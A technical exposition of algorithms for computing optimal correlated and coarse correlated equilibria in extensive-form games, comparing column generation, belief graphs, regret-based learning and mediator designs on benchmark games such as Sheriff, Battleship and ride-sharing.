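In the first round, the search gives no weight to refusals, so it picks a plan with the highest welfare, 12. Player 1 would refuse this plan and keep, so the mediator can't use it yet and welfare stays at 4. The second search now gives weight to refusals and finds a plan under which Player 1 gets 4 more than by refusing. The mediator can then mix all three plans with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, which gives the optimal welfare of 28/3.

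The second search could have returned "guess t, give" instead of "guess t, keep", because both plans score 32 when c₂ = 0. If the mediator used "guess t, give", Player 2 would gain by refusing and playing R, so the loop would have needed at least one more round.

The scores also give an upper bound on welfare. In any equilibrium, accepting is on average at least as good as refusing, so the terms multiplied by cᵢ can't lower the equilibrium's average score. So no equilibrium can have a welfare above γ plus the highest score. In the example, this bound is 12 after the first round, 36 after the second and 28/3 after the third. The bound can rise from one round to the next, so it makes sense to keep the lowest value found.

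### Searching leaf by leaf

Celli and colleagues built their 2019 algorithm for NFCCE on such a search. Their program represents the mediator's distribution using whole plans and the players' refusals using sequences. It has one variable for each joint plan, plus the usual values v, but only |Q₁| + |Q₂| + 3 constraints, where |Qᵢ| is the number of player i's sequences. For the smallest Sheriff game, the program has 289 constraints.

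Scoring all the joint plans one by one would take exponential time. In a two-player game without chance moves, however, a joint plan leads to exactly one leaf, and the score splits into parts:

- W(π) + c₁U₁(π) + c₂U₂(π) depends only on the leaf.
- −c₁U₁(y₁, π₂) depends only on Player 2's plan.
- −c₂U₂(π₁, y₂) depends only on Player 1's plan.

The search goes through the leaves in turn. Once we fix a leaf, the first part is constant, and each player's plan must contain that player's moves on the path to the leaf. Player 2's other moves are free, and the best choice minimizes what Player 1 gets by refusing. The same holds with the players swapped. Neither choice affects the other, so the algorithm solves for each player separately, with one pass up the tree.

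In the give-or-keep game, once the search fixes the leaf where Player 2 plays Lt and Player 1 guesses t, the only choice left is Player 1's move after R. If Player 2 refuses, they get 0 from "keep" and 12 from "give", so the search picks "keep" whenever c₂ is positive. The smallest Sheriff game has 396 leaves, and the search makes 792 such passes instead of comparing more than a million joint plans.

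Celli and colleagues' pseudocode chooses the best action at each node separately, so it could prescribe two different moves within one information set. A program has to add up each action's values over all nodes of the information set before choosing.

This search gives another proof that finding an optimal NFCCE takes polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves. The dual program has few variables and one constraint for each joint plan. The search finds the most violated constraint, which is enough for the ellipsoid method to solve the dual and produce an optimal distribution.

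Because the ellipsoid method is slow in practice, Celli and colleagues instead use the simplex method, adding one column per round. Each search for a column still takes polynomial time, but the simplex method can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

### Why chance moves break the separation

With a chance move, a joint plan leads to one leaf for each chance outcome, so fixing a single leaf no longer fixes the first part of the score. In the two-bit game, every joint plan leads to four leaves, one for each deal. Fixing all four at once determines both players' plans completely, so going through every such combination means going through all sixteen joint plans.

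With a third player, the difficulty comes from a different part of the score. What Player 1 can get by refusing then depends on the plans of Players 2 and 3 together, so the search would have to choose those two plans jointly, which is NP-hard even without chance moves.

### Searching with an integer program

For such games, Celli and colleagues replace the pass through the leaves with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each leaf has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and exactly one leaf gets the 1. The solver chooses this leaf together with a sequence-form strategy for each player, which must give probability 1 to that player's sequences on the path to the leaf. The strategies may be fractional away from the path, but some pair of pure plans always has the same score.

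To handle chance, the program averages the payoffs over the chance moves and picks one leaf for each complete series of chance moves. With three players, it needs three more sets of 0–1 variables, one per player. Each set marks the leaves that can still be reached under the other two players' plans if that player refuses. These programs can take exponential time to solve, but commercial solvers are often quick.

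Celli and colleagues compared the two searches on random two-player games without chance moves. They generated twenty games of each size and allowed twelve hours for each run:

| Depth of the tree | Moves per decision | Leaf by leaf | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 440 s | 8.1 s |
| 10 | 2 | 1,122 s | 23.4 s |
| 12 | 2 | 41,421 s (only 1 of 20 games solved) | 392 s |
| 13 | 2 | Too large | 3,368 s |

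The games of depth 13 have more than 10,000 sequences for the two players combined, but on average the method needed only about six rounds to find a first solution and nine more to reach the optimum. It also solved three-card Goofspiel with a shuffled prize deck, where a program with all joint plans would have more than 50 trillion variables. Solving it took 1.7 seconds when the prize was discarded after a tied bid and 100.6 seconds when the players split it.

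Random payoffs may make these games easier to solve than realistic ones, since the integer version didn't finish the smaller three-round Sheriff game within a day.

### Letting one player mix

Each joint plan adds little to a program that may need thousands of them. Research on team games, in which teammates share their payoffs and coordinate against an adversary, led to a larger building block. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) used column generation for these games, adding the team's best joint reply to the adversary's current strategy in each round. A later algorithm, as *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022) describes it, uses the larger block, a plan that prescribes a pure strategy for one team member and a mixed strategy for the other.

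A semi-randomised correlation plan can represent a mixture of exponentially many joint plans, since one player can mix using any sequence-form strategy. To describe these plans with the balance equations, it is enough to take the von Stengel-Forges polytope and require the other player's own entries, such as v(σ₁, ∅) for every σ₁, to be 0 or 1.

This extra condition removes all the invalid vectors. If v(σ₁, ∅) is 0, the balance equations make every entry v(σ₁, σ₂) equal to 0. If v(σ₁, ∅) is 1, Player 1's alternatives to the moves in σ₁ all have probability 0, so v(σ₁, σ₂) must equal v(∅, σ₂). In both cases v(σ₁, σ₂) is the product v(σ₁, ∅) · v(∅, σ₂), which the mediator can produce by drawing the two players' moves independently. The invalid vector that gives a win on every deal of the two-bit game fails the condition because all of its single-move entries are 1/2.

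Every pair of pure plans is itself semi-randomised, so mixtures of semi-randomised plans give exactly the valid correlation plans, whichever player uses the pure plan.

### Letting either player re-optimise

The method for team games is one-sided: it fixes in advance which player mixes. Zhang and colleagues turned it into a two-sided method for optimal NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE. They keep a list of strategies for each player, m₁¹, m₁², … and m₂¹, m₂², …, and let the linear program combine any strategy on one player's list with a new strategy for the other player. They call this linear program the master program. It has the same objective and incentive inequalities as before, but the condition that ξ is valid becomes

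ξ(σ₁, σ₂) = Σ over t of [m₁ᵗ(σ₁) · x₂ᵗ(σ₂) + x₁ᵗ(σ₁) · m₂ᵗ(σ₂)].

The strategies m are fixed, and the solver chooses the strategies x. Each x satisfies the usual sequence-form equations, except that its entry for the empty sequence is the weight of that combination instead of 1. The weights add up to 1. Every product contains only one unknown, so the program is linear.

The give-or-keep game shows how much this can add. Suppose the lists contain "guess h, keep" and "guess t, keep" for Player 1, and Lh and R for Player 2.

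| Who may choose new strategies | Best NFCCE welfare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only Player 2 | 4 | Player 1 never gives |
| Only Player 1 | 4 | Without Lt, tips about h and t are worthless |
| Either player | 28/3 | All three necessary joint plans are available |

In the last row, the program combines "guess h, keep" with Lh and "guess t, keep" with Lt, a new strategy for Player 2. It then combines R with "give", a new strategy for Player 1. A one-sided method would need at least one more round to reach these combinations.

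### The loop

The complete procedure is:

1. Put a uniformly random strategy for each player on the lists.
2. Solve the master program. If no combination of strategies on the lists is an equilibrium, minimise the largest gain from refusing instead of maximising welfare.
3. Read the prices and the players' refusal strategies from the dual solution.
4. Choose which player plays the pure part, and find the semi-randomised plan with the highest score at these prices. If step 2 minimised the gain from refusing, leave welfare out of the score.
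5. If step 2 found an equilibrium and the new plan's score is no higher than the tolerance, stop. The current equilibrium is optimal up to that tolerance.
6. Otherwise, add both players' strategies from the new plan to the lists and go back to step 2.

For EFCCE and EFCE, the refusal strategies in the score also specify where a player refuses. The rest of the loop stays the same.

Step 4, the pricing problem, is a mixed-integer program and usually the hard part. Zhang and colleagues first solve it without the 0–1 condition, as an ordinary linear program. If the solution is semi-randomised anyway, it is the best one, and they skip the integer program. Otherwise they solve the integer program. The solver usually finds several good plans before the best one, without extra computation, and they add those to the lists too.

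The 2022 version of the paper misprints the pricing objective, using the current plan's welfare instead of the new plan's. The journal version has the correct formula.

The mediator's payoff in the zero-sum game against the deviator now includes welfare. The pricing problem is to find the mediator's best reply to the current prices and refusal strategies. The loop stops when no reply improves on the current plan.

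### Comparing the methods

Zhang and colleagues compared column generation with the correlation DAG in 2022. They adapted the one-sided method from team games as a baseline. They used Gurobi 9.5 and gave each run 4 threads, 64 GB of memory and six hours.

The ride-sharing game is the most relevant test because it is the only two-player game in the paper that isn't triangle-free. Two drivers start at random places on a small road map, where each place has one request with a fixed reward. The first driver to arrive collects the reward, and if both arrive at once, neither does. The drivers see each other only when they are at the same place or neighbouring ones. The game ends when they have served all the requests or used up their moves.

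The table shows the times for an optimal EFCCE, with the games in order of their number of relevant pairs:

| Game | Relevant pairs | k | One-sided | Two-sided | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-sharing, map 1, 2 moves | 613 | 15 | 0.08 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
| Ride-sharing, map 2, 2 moves | 701 | 15 | 0.13 s | 0.08 s | 0.20 s |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 2, 2 rounds | 3,717 | 12 | 12 s | 0.96 s | 0.02 s |
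| Battleship, 2 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | 11,049 | 8 | 1 min 56 s | 20 s | 0.05 s |
| Ride-sharing, map 2, 3 moves | 13,277 | 44 | 1 min 51 s | 56 s | Out of memory |
| Ride-sharing, map 1, 3 moves | 15,063 | 40 | 2 min 10 s | 1 min 28 s | Out of memory |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 2, 3 rounds | 33,633 | 12 | 1 h 1 min | 5 min 52 s | 0.23 s |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 3, 3 rounds | 95,768 | 12 | Over 6 h | 1 h 26 min | 1.51 s |
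| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | 264,541 | 12 | Over 6 h | 1 h 5 min | 1.38 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 3 rounds | 3.9 million | 12 | Over 6 h | Over 6 h | 33 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 4 rounds | 26.4 million | 12 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 13 min 15 s |

Two games show the contrast best. In the ride-sharing game with map 2 and three moves per driver (RS23 in the paper), the graph ran out of memory, while the two-sided method found the best EFCCE in 56 seconds. In three-round Battleship on the larger grid (B323), the graph took 33 seconds, while the two-sided method didn't finish in six hours. B323 has almost fifty times as many leaves as RS23, but its k is only 12, compared with 44 for RS23.

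Zhang and colleagues explain the results by k, which fits where the graph fails. But the times for column generation follow the number of relevant pairs much more closely, rising almost without exception down the table, whatever k is. This makes sense because every master program and pricing problem has to represent a vector with one entry per relevant pair.

The two-sided method was faster than the one-sided method in every EFCCE run that both completed. For NFCCE, the one-sided method was slightly faster on map 2, taking 2.63 seconds against 3.12 in the three-move game. The two-sided method's largest measured gain was for NFCCE in two-round Battleship on the larger grid, where it cut the time from more than 13 minutes to 14 seconds.

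The choice of concept matters at least as much as the choice of method. These are the results for RS23:

| Concept | Best welfare | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | 10.961 | 2.63 s | 3.12 s |
| EFCCE | 10.820 | 1 min 51 s | 56 s |
| EFCE | 10.791 | Over 6 h | 6 min 35 s |

The best NFCCE's value is only about 1.6% higher than the best EFCE's, but the two-sided method took more than a hundred times as long to find the EFCE.

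Although the table is long, its evidence for column generation in games that need it comes from a handful of ride-sharing games, only two of which have a large k. Sheriff and Battleship have no chance moves, so a designer could solve them directly with the balance equations and wouldn't need either method. For the EFCCE of B323, solving directly took 2 minutes 14 seconds, which was slower than the graph but far faster than column generation.

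Experiments on team games add some support. In three-player Kuhn poker with two players colluding against the third, the two-sided method took 0.47 seconds with a deck of twelve cards (k = 24), while the graph ran out of memory. In a bridge endgame with three cards per player and k = 141, the graph also ran out of memory, the two-sided method took 53 minutes, and the one-sided method didn't finish. But in a version of Leduc poker with k = 4 and 775,148 leaves, the graph took 3.5 seconds and the two-sided method took more than four hours. Teammates share their payoffs and have no reason to deviate, so these programs lack the players' incentive inequalities. The runs also stopped at a precision of 0.5% of the payoff range.

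### Which method to use

If the game has two players and passes the triangle test, the program with the balance equations is the obvious choice, and column generation has little advantage. The graph may be even faster than the program when k is small.

For other two-player games, k and the number of relevant pairs are easy to compute before solving. With k around 15 or less, the graph is the better choice and often takes seconds. With k around 40 or more, it is likely to run out of memory. The experiments include no general two-player game between these values, and the bounds on the graph's size are too loose to determine which method to use. It is therefore sensible to start building the graph with a memory limit and switch methods if it reaches that limit. Gurobi's automatic simplification step sometimes makes the graph's linear program numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues ran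 it with and without that step for the journal version.

When the graph doesn't fit, two-sided column generation is the method to try. On the hardware used in 2022, computing an EFCCE took a minute or two with about 15,000 relevant pairs and more than an hour with 100,000. With millions, it is unlikely to finish. If the players can commit before play, solving for an NFCCE instead can be considerably faster.

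Of these methods, only the graph has published timings for optimal equilibria with three or more players. It found an optimal EFCCE of three-player Kuhn poker in 0.93 seconds with four cards and 47 seconds with five. Column generation extends to more players in principle, but in each column only one player can mix while the others play pure plans, so each column adds less. The published values for three players need checking, because Player 1's best NFCCE payoff in a small Leduc poker game is 1.079 in the 2022 version and 2.450 in the journal version.

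A designer may soon not have to choose between the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2024 Youzhi Zhang, An and Zeng combined the team version of the graph with column generation, and that the combination can also compute optimal equilibria.

Column generation can also be stopped early, which helps when time is short. Once the master program has found an equilibrium, every later round produces a valid equilibrium and an upper bound on the optimum, so a designer who stops knows how much welfare might be missing. The linear program for the graph gives no equilibrium or bound if it runs out of memory.

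## Approximate answers when the game is too large

When a game is too large for both the graph and column generation, a designer can let simulated players learn by playing it many times. Each player stores only a current strategy and some running totals, and the number of totals grows with the size of that player's own part of the tree. This learning approaches an equilibrium, but often a poor one. Steering it towards the best equilibrium requires working with joint plans again, which brings back much of the difficulty.

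### Regret and NFCCE

Suppose the players play T rounds and keep a log of the plans they used. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually earned:

Rᵢ = max over y of Σ over t of [Uᵢ(y, π₋ᵢ in round t) − Uᵢ(π in round t)].

A mediator can pick a round from the log at random and recommend the plans used in it. A player who refuses and plays y earns, on average, what y would have earned against the other players' plans in the log. Player i can therefore gain at most Rᵢ/T by refusing, so the log is an NFCCE up to an error equal to the largest average regret. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) restates this link for games in general. Standard learning methods keep regret below a constant multiple of √T whatever the other players do, so the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

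The mediator has to draw one round for everybody. Averaging each player's strategy separately would destroy the correlation.

One such method is regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its accumulated regret, counting negative regret as zero. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies a rule of this kind at every information set, making one pass through the player's decisions each round.

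In the give-or-keep game, this method settles after the first round. Both players start by choosing at random. Player 2 expects 2 in that round and would have expected 6 from always choosing R, so R has a regret of 4 and the other two moves have a regret of −2. Player 1 would have done better to keep after R. From the second round on, Player 2 always chooses R, Player 1 always keeps, and neither player's regret grows. After 400 rounds, neither player can gain more than 4/400 = 0.01 by refusing the log.

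Welfare approaches 1, while the best EFCCE has a welfare of 4 and the best NFCCE has a welfare of 28/3. No NFCCE of this game has a welfare below 1, because Player 1 can secure at least 1 by guessing at random and keeping, and Player 2 never gets less than 0.

### Learning an EFCCE

The regret above covers only refusals before play. *Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and Sandholm, 2021) defines a version for EFCCE, the coarse trigger regret. For an information set I and a continuation β, consider the change that replaces everything from I on with β in every logged plan whose own moves lead to I, and leaves other plans as they are. The regret is the largest total gain from any such change. Dividing the largest regret by T gives the log's error as an EFCCE.

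In a six-round log that matches the best NFCCE of the give-or-keep game, four rounds are "R, give". Player 1's ordinary regret is zero, but replacing "give" with "keep" at R would gain 1 in each of those four rounds, so the average coarse trigger regret is 2/3.

The error is weighted by the probability of reaching I. If play reaches I in one round out of a hundred, an error of 0.01 still allows a player who gets there to gain 1.

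To keep this regret low, each player runs many small learners:

1. At every information set I, one learner proposes a continuation β from I on.
2. Another learner gives each information set a weight λ(I), with the weights adding up to 1.
3. The player looks for a strategy q that would not change if, with probability λ(I), they switched at I to the continuation proposed there.
4. After the round, the learners find out what the switches would have earned and update.

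Applying the mixture of switches leaves q unchanged, so the player's payoff also stays the same. The learners' low regret about switches therefore means that the player has low coarse trigger regret.

The third step needs no search. Let I′ run over I and the player's earlier information sets on the way to it. Then

q(Ia) = [Σ over I′ of λ(I′) · q(σ(I′)) · β(Ia)] / [Σ over I′ of λ(I′)],

where each β(Ia) is the probability of reaching and playing a under the continuation proposed at I′. The values of q on the right belong to shorter sequences, so one pass down the tree finds them all. If every weight in the denominator is zero, any split works, and the algorithm divides the probability equally.

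For the seller with a sound car, suppose the opening decision and the decision after a refusal have weight 1/2 each. The first learner proposes offering with probability 0.8 and then driving half the time. The second proposes always driving. Then q(O) = 0.8 and q(OD) = ½ · 0.4 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.6, so after a refusal the seller drives with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

EFCE makes this step harder because a switch can depend on the recommended move. Suppose a seller told to keep would offer instead with probability 0.3, and a seller told to offer would keep instead with probability 0.2. The strategy that these switches leave unchanged offers with probability 0.6, since 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6 · 0.2. This strategy is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between the actions. The player would have to solve for several such distributions in every round. In an EFCCE the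 player decides whether to deviate before hearing the recommended move, so the probabilities of different actions at I do not depend on each other.

Farina and colleagues prove that each learner's regret after T rounds is at most 2U|Σ|√T, where U is the range of payoffs and |Σ| is the number of the player's sequences. When the players draw pure plans, the log is an EFCCE with an error of order 1/√T with high probability. The guarantee is weak in practice. With 100 sequences and payoffs between 0 and 1, it ensures an average regret below 0.01 only after 400 million rounds.

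Learning was much faster in the experiments, which covered three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, and two-player Battleship. After the same number of rounds, the new method had a smaller EFCCE error in all four games than an earlier method for EFCE. In Goofspiel it reached an exact EFCCE after about 500 rounds. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since the older one was designed to find a stricter equilibrium. Avoiding stationary distributions saved about 30% of the time per round in Battleship and little in the other games, where players have fewer actions.

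### What a few rounds cannot achieve

If the players choose independently in each of T rounds, the record of play is a mixture of T strategy profiles, and within each profile the players' strategies are independent. Researchers have used this fact to prove limits on what any efficient learning method can achieve.

*The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) considers three-player game trees with N information sets and a fixed permitted error. It shows that polynomial-time learners need a number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of log N, unless every problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Known methods need roughly N rounds, times a logarithmic factor, so there is little room for improvement.

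The proof builds a tree that repeats a hard game many times. If the mixture contains only a few profiles, the players can work out from earlier repetitions which profile the mediator drew. Their play is then no longer correlated, and they face the hard problem of finding a Nash equilibrium.

Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* that high welfare is harder still to achieve, even in one-shot games, where an ordinary linear program finds the best coarse equilibrium in polynomial time. Their proof uses a game in which two players each name a vertex of a network. If the vertices are joined or identical, each player gets 1/2, plus a tiny bonus γ/2 if they are identical. A player can instead bet on the vertex that the other will name, and wins k/2 from the other player if the guess is right. Such bets are unprofitable only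 if the players spread their choices over about k vertices, and high welfare requires those vertices to form a clique.

With k = 4 and a clique of four vertices, a larger mixture collects more of the bonus:

| Independent profiles in the mixture | How the players choose | Chance of naming the same vertex | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each picks any of the four | 1/4 | 1 + γ/4 |
| 2 | The mediator picks a pair of vertices, and each player picks from it | 1/2 | 1 + γ/2 |
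| 4 | The mediator picks the vertex | 1 | 1 + γ |

A player who refuses faces each vertex with probability 1/4 in every row, so all three are coarse correlated equilibria. An algorithm that finds a nearly optimal mixture of T profiles also finds a clique within a factor of 2T of the largest. Approximating the largest clique that well is NP-hard even for T = n^(1−δ), where n is the number of actions and δ is any positive constant.

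Efficient learners therefore need about n rounds to reach near-optimal welfare with high accuracy, even if they know the whole game and a central authority coordinates them. A mixture of n profiles can represent any joint distribution, with one profile for each row, so this limit no longer applies once the mixture has n profiles. The same hardness holds if the designer cares about one player's payoff or the worst-off player's payoff.

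### Making the mediator a learner

A mediator who chooses joint plans can correlate the players within a single round, so this limit does not apply to it. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* uses such a mediator to find optimal equilibria. The method moves the incentive conditions into the objective, with a price λ on every violation:

maximise over μ: W(μ) − λ · Σ over i of Gᵢ(μ).

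Here W(μ) is welfare and Gᵢ(μ) is the most player i can gain by deviating, or zero if no deviation helps. For a fixed λ, this is again a zero-sum game between the mediator and a deviator.

In the give-or-keep game, "R, then give" has a welfare of 12, and Player 1 gains 1 by refusing it and keeping. Its score is therefore 12 − λ. With λ = 2 the score is 10, more than the 28/3 of the best NFCCE, so the mediator would choose a plan that Player 1 refuses. With λ = 3 the score is 9, which is less than 28/3. The score equals 28/3 at λ = 8/3, the dual multiplier found earlier for Player 1's constraint. Above this critical value, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original one. Every game has a finite critical value, but it can be large, and the designer usually doesn't know it in advance.

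In each round of the algorithm, the mediator picks a strategy and the deviator picks a refusal strategy for each player. Both then update their strategies with a learning method such as CFR. After T rounds, the mediator uses the average of its strategies.

A larger λ makes the rewards larger, so the error in the zero-sum game grows to about λ/√T, and welfare can fall short of the optimum by this much. But a larger λ also limits the possible gain from refusing, which is about 1/λ + 1/√T, where the second term is the same error divided by λ. Setting λ = T^(1/4) makes both the welfare shortfall and the gain from refusing about T^(−1/4). Optimistic methods, which predict the opponent's next move from the last one, improve the rate to T^(−1/2). In some versions, the mediator's latest strategy approaches the set of optimal equilibria, so no averaging is necessary.

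The second version of the method avoids large penalties by testing whether an equilibrium can reach a welfare target. The deviator may now look for a profitable refusal or claim that welfare falls short of the target, so the mediator can avoid a loss only if some equilibrium reaches it. If each game is solved exactly, a search between 0 and 12 in the give-or-keep game would find that targets of 6 and 9 are reachable and that 10.5, 9.75 and 9.375 are not. These five zero-sum games place the optimum of 9.33 between 9 and 9.375. If the games are solved only to within an error of ε, and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the resulting welfare is within 2ε of the best and nobody gains more than ε by refusing.

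The bounded rewards matter when neural networks replace exact strategies. Deep reinforcement learning failed with the large penalties of the first version but worked with the second version on a four-round auction with two bidders. It found a mechanism with revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. Bidders in the four-round auction report to the mediator, so the result does not test the method for NFCCE or EFCCE.

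### Where the mediator's forgetting still costs

The experiments compared the first version with linear programming on 23 games, with an hour per run and a permitted error of 1% of the payoff range. These are the times for some of the larger or harder games:

| Game | Nodes | NFCCE, linear program | NFCCE, learning | EFCCE, linear program | EFCCE, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player Kuhn poker, 5 cards | 1,501 | 49 s | 0.76 s | 46 s | 0.67 s |
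| Ride-sharing, map 1, 3 moves | 6,274 | Over 1 h | 14.7 s | Over 1 h | 15.5 s |
| Ride-sharing, map 2, 3 moves | 6,238 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 grid, 4 rounds | 1.4 million | 38 s | 2.7 s | Over 1 h | 3 min 1 s |
| Sheriff, largest version | 1.3 million | 3 min 43 s | 11.7 s | Over 1 h | 39 s |
| Leduc poker, largest version | 1.3 million | Over 1 h | 1 min 7 s | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |

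Learning was often more than ten times as fast as the linear program. But its times are the best over several parameter settings, and a designer would first have to find good ones. The linear program's times also depend on the setup, since the 2022 experiments solved for the EFCCE of the same Battleship game in about 13 minutes.

An error of 1% can matter too. In the give-or-keep game it would be 0.12, which corresponds to a welfare difference of 0.32 at Player 1's multiplier of 8/3.

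Learning replaces the linear-programming solver, but the mediator still needs a description of all the joint plans it can mix. For NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE, that description is the graph of beliefs, which can be exponentially large in k because of the mediator's forgetting. Each round of learning has to go through the whole graph. This is an obstacle in the second ride-sharing game, where two-sided column generation remains the better choice because it doesn't need the graph.

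### Steering players who learn for themselves

The players so far have been simulated. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers real players who run their own learning methods, and a mediator who pays them to follow a chosen equilibrium. The average payment can shrink towards zero as the players' regret falls.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to a mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only how each round went. The mediator uses payments to learn payoff differences, computes the best EFCE with the penalty method above, and steers the players towards it. Over T rounds, the shortfall in the mediator's objective shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. The payment shrinks very slowly, since T^(−1/8) falls to 0.1 only after 100 million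 rounds.

The result also assumes that players learn separately in each context the mediator announces and have low regret in each. The bound on the number of observations contains a factor, and the only limit Yorulmaz and Başar give for that factor is a multiple of the number of joint plans. They tested the method on Kuhn poker and on a stag hunt, which is a one-shot coordination game, so it has not been shown to work on large trees.

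Another extension, *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026), goes beyond finite trees. It combines linear programming with no-regret learning to optimise the mediator's objective in games with a continuous population of players.

### A mediator who listens

A designer can also avoid the exponential graph by changing the mediator. In a communication equilibrium, players report what they know during play, and the mediator remembers these reports and uses them to advise everyone. Players may lie, so the scheme must give them a reason to report honestly and follow the advice. In a full-certification equilibrium, players cannot lie but may stay silent. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) proves that the best equilibrium of either kind can be computed in polynomial time for any number of players, even when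 chance moves are private.

The satisfiability game shows why the hardness disappears. Once Player 1 reports the clause, the mediator can pick a literal and tell Player 2 the value that makes it true. It can make x true for one clause and false for another, so it never has to find a satisfying assignment, and welfare is 2 for every formula. The same freedom makes a welfare of 2 possible in the two-bit game.

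A mediator with perfect recall has an ordinary sequence-form strategy, so the linear program needs no graph of beliefs. For communication equilibria, the program's size grows with the number of nodes times the number of sequences, because a lying player may pretend to have followed any sequence. For full certification, its size is almost linear in the size of the tree. The theorem also covers cases where players can tell some lies but not others, provided that a player who can pretend to be at information set I can also send every other message available at I.

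Zhang and Sandholm compared the best welfare achievable under the old and new mediators. In each pair below, the first number is for a mediator that forgets and the second is for one that remembers, both with players who cannot lie. The last column is for communication equilibria, in which players can lie.

| Game | NFCCE | EFCCE | EFCE | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, smallest version | 13.64 / 50 | 9.565 / 10 | 9.078 / 10 | 0.820 |
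| Battleship, 2 × 2 grid, 2 rounds | 0 / 0 | −0.525 / −0.525 | −0.525 / −0.525 | −0.750 |
| Ride-sharing, map 1, 3 moves | 9.398 / 9.622 | 9.385 / 9.622 | 9.367 / 9.622 | 9.592 |
| Ride-sharing, map 2, 3 moves | 10.961 / 11.516 | 10.820 / 11.513 | 10.791 / 11.485 | 11.464 |

The value of 50 in Sheriff means that all ten items always get through. If the Sheriff refuses at the start, a mediator that remembers the refusal can tell the Smuggler to load nothing, so the Sheriff gains nothing by inspecting. An NFCCE mediator can't react to a refusal in this way.

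Two-way communication can make the designer worse off. If the Smuggler can lie, welfare drops to 0.820, far below the best EFCE, because a Smuggler who has loaded the wrong cargo can claim to have obeyed and still receive the passcode that an EFCE mediator would withhold.

When players can't lie, a mediator that remembers can do everything a forgetful one can. The second number in each pair is therefore an upper bound on the first, and it is quick to compute even when computing the first is NP-hard. For the EFCCE of the first ride-sharing game, the bound is 2.5% too high and took 0.07 seconds to compute, while the exact value took 1 minute 28 seconds. The communication program is much larger and ran out of memory on two-round Battleship with the 3 × 2 grid.

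Zhang and Sandholm argue that many stated applications of correlated equilibrium should use these concepts instead, because a rational mediator has no reason to forget. This argument is convincing for a ride-sharing platform, which already tracks its drivers. It doesn't apply to colluding bidders who can't exchange messages during the auction, or to players who won't reveal their private information to anyone. In those cases, the mediator has to fix its advice without hearing from the players, and finding the best equilibrium remains NP-hard.

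## Turning the solution into recommendations and checking it

A mediator needs a list of joint plans to draw from, but most of the exact methods return a vector of probabilities or flows. Converting these numbers into plans takes little time. Anyone who has the game tree and the list of plans can then check the solution by recomputing the payoffs and incentives without the solver.

### Drawing from a correlation plan

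In a triangle-free game, the solver returns a vector v that satisfies the balance equations. The mediator can draw one action at a time, in the order in which Farina and Sandholm fill in the vector:

1. Start with the empty sequence for both players.
2. For each pair of sequences drawn so far, find the information sets that can come next and group them into stars. Draw the action at the centre of each star before those at the outer information sets.
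3. At an information set I, draw action a with probability v(Ia, τ)/v(σ(I), τ). Here τ is the longest sequence already drawn for the other player that is relevant to I.
4. Continue until each player has an action at every information set that their own plan can reach.

A player who reaches any other point has refused, so the mediator needs no recommendation there. Each draw assigns an entry's whole value to one action, chosen with probability equal to that action's share of the value, so the average over many draws is v.

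For the best NFCCE of the give-or-keep game, this procedure draws R with "guess h, give" or "guess t, give" (probability 1/3 each), Lh with "guess h, keep" (1/6) and Lt with "guess t, keep" (1/6). If we instead drew each player's moves independently, using their overall frequencies, R and "give" would occur together only 4/9 of the time, half the guesses after L would be wrong, and welfare would fall from 28/3 to 56/9 (about 6.22). Both players would also gain by refusing.

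The mediator can also turn v into an explicit list of joint plans and their probabilities. It draws one joint plan as above, finds the smallest entry of v among those the plan uses, gives the plan that probability, and subtracts it from all of those entries. What remains still satisfies the balance equations once rescaled, so the mediator can repeat the step until nothing is left. In the give-or-keep game, "R; guess h, give" gets probability 1/3 because ξ(h, R) = 1/3, and three more steps produce the other plans. Each step reduces at least one entry to zero, so the list has at most as many plans as v has entries.

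### Drawing from a belief graph or a column-generation mixture

In the belief graph, the mediator draws its advice in proportion to the flows, as in the earlier example. The branches that follow a choice can't give different moves for the same information set, because any two nodes in the set that are still possible under the advice so far are linked, and the graph keeps linked nodes in one belief. A complete set of choices in the graph therefore corresponds to a single joint plan, as Zhang and colleagues prove in *Team Belief DAG*.

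If the mediator can send messages during play, it can postpone most of these draws. In the earlier game with two private bits and ten public moves, a full plan requires a choice at 1,023 public states, but one play passes through only ten of them. The mediator can make those ten choices as they come up, as long as it ignores any refusals when choosing.

Column generation already returns a mixture. In the older method of Celli and colleagues, each item in the mixture is a pure joint plan with its probability. In the two-sided method of Zhang and colleagues, each item pairs a stored strategy for one player with a new strategy for the other, with the new strategy multiplied by the item's weight. The mediator then picks an item with probability equal to its weight, divides the new strategy by that weight, and draws each player's plan independently from these strategies.

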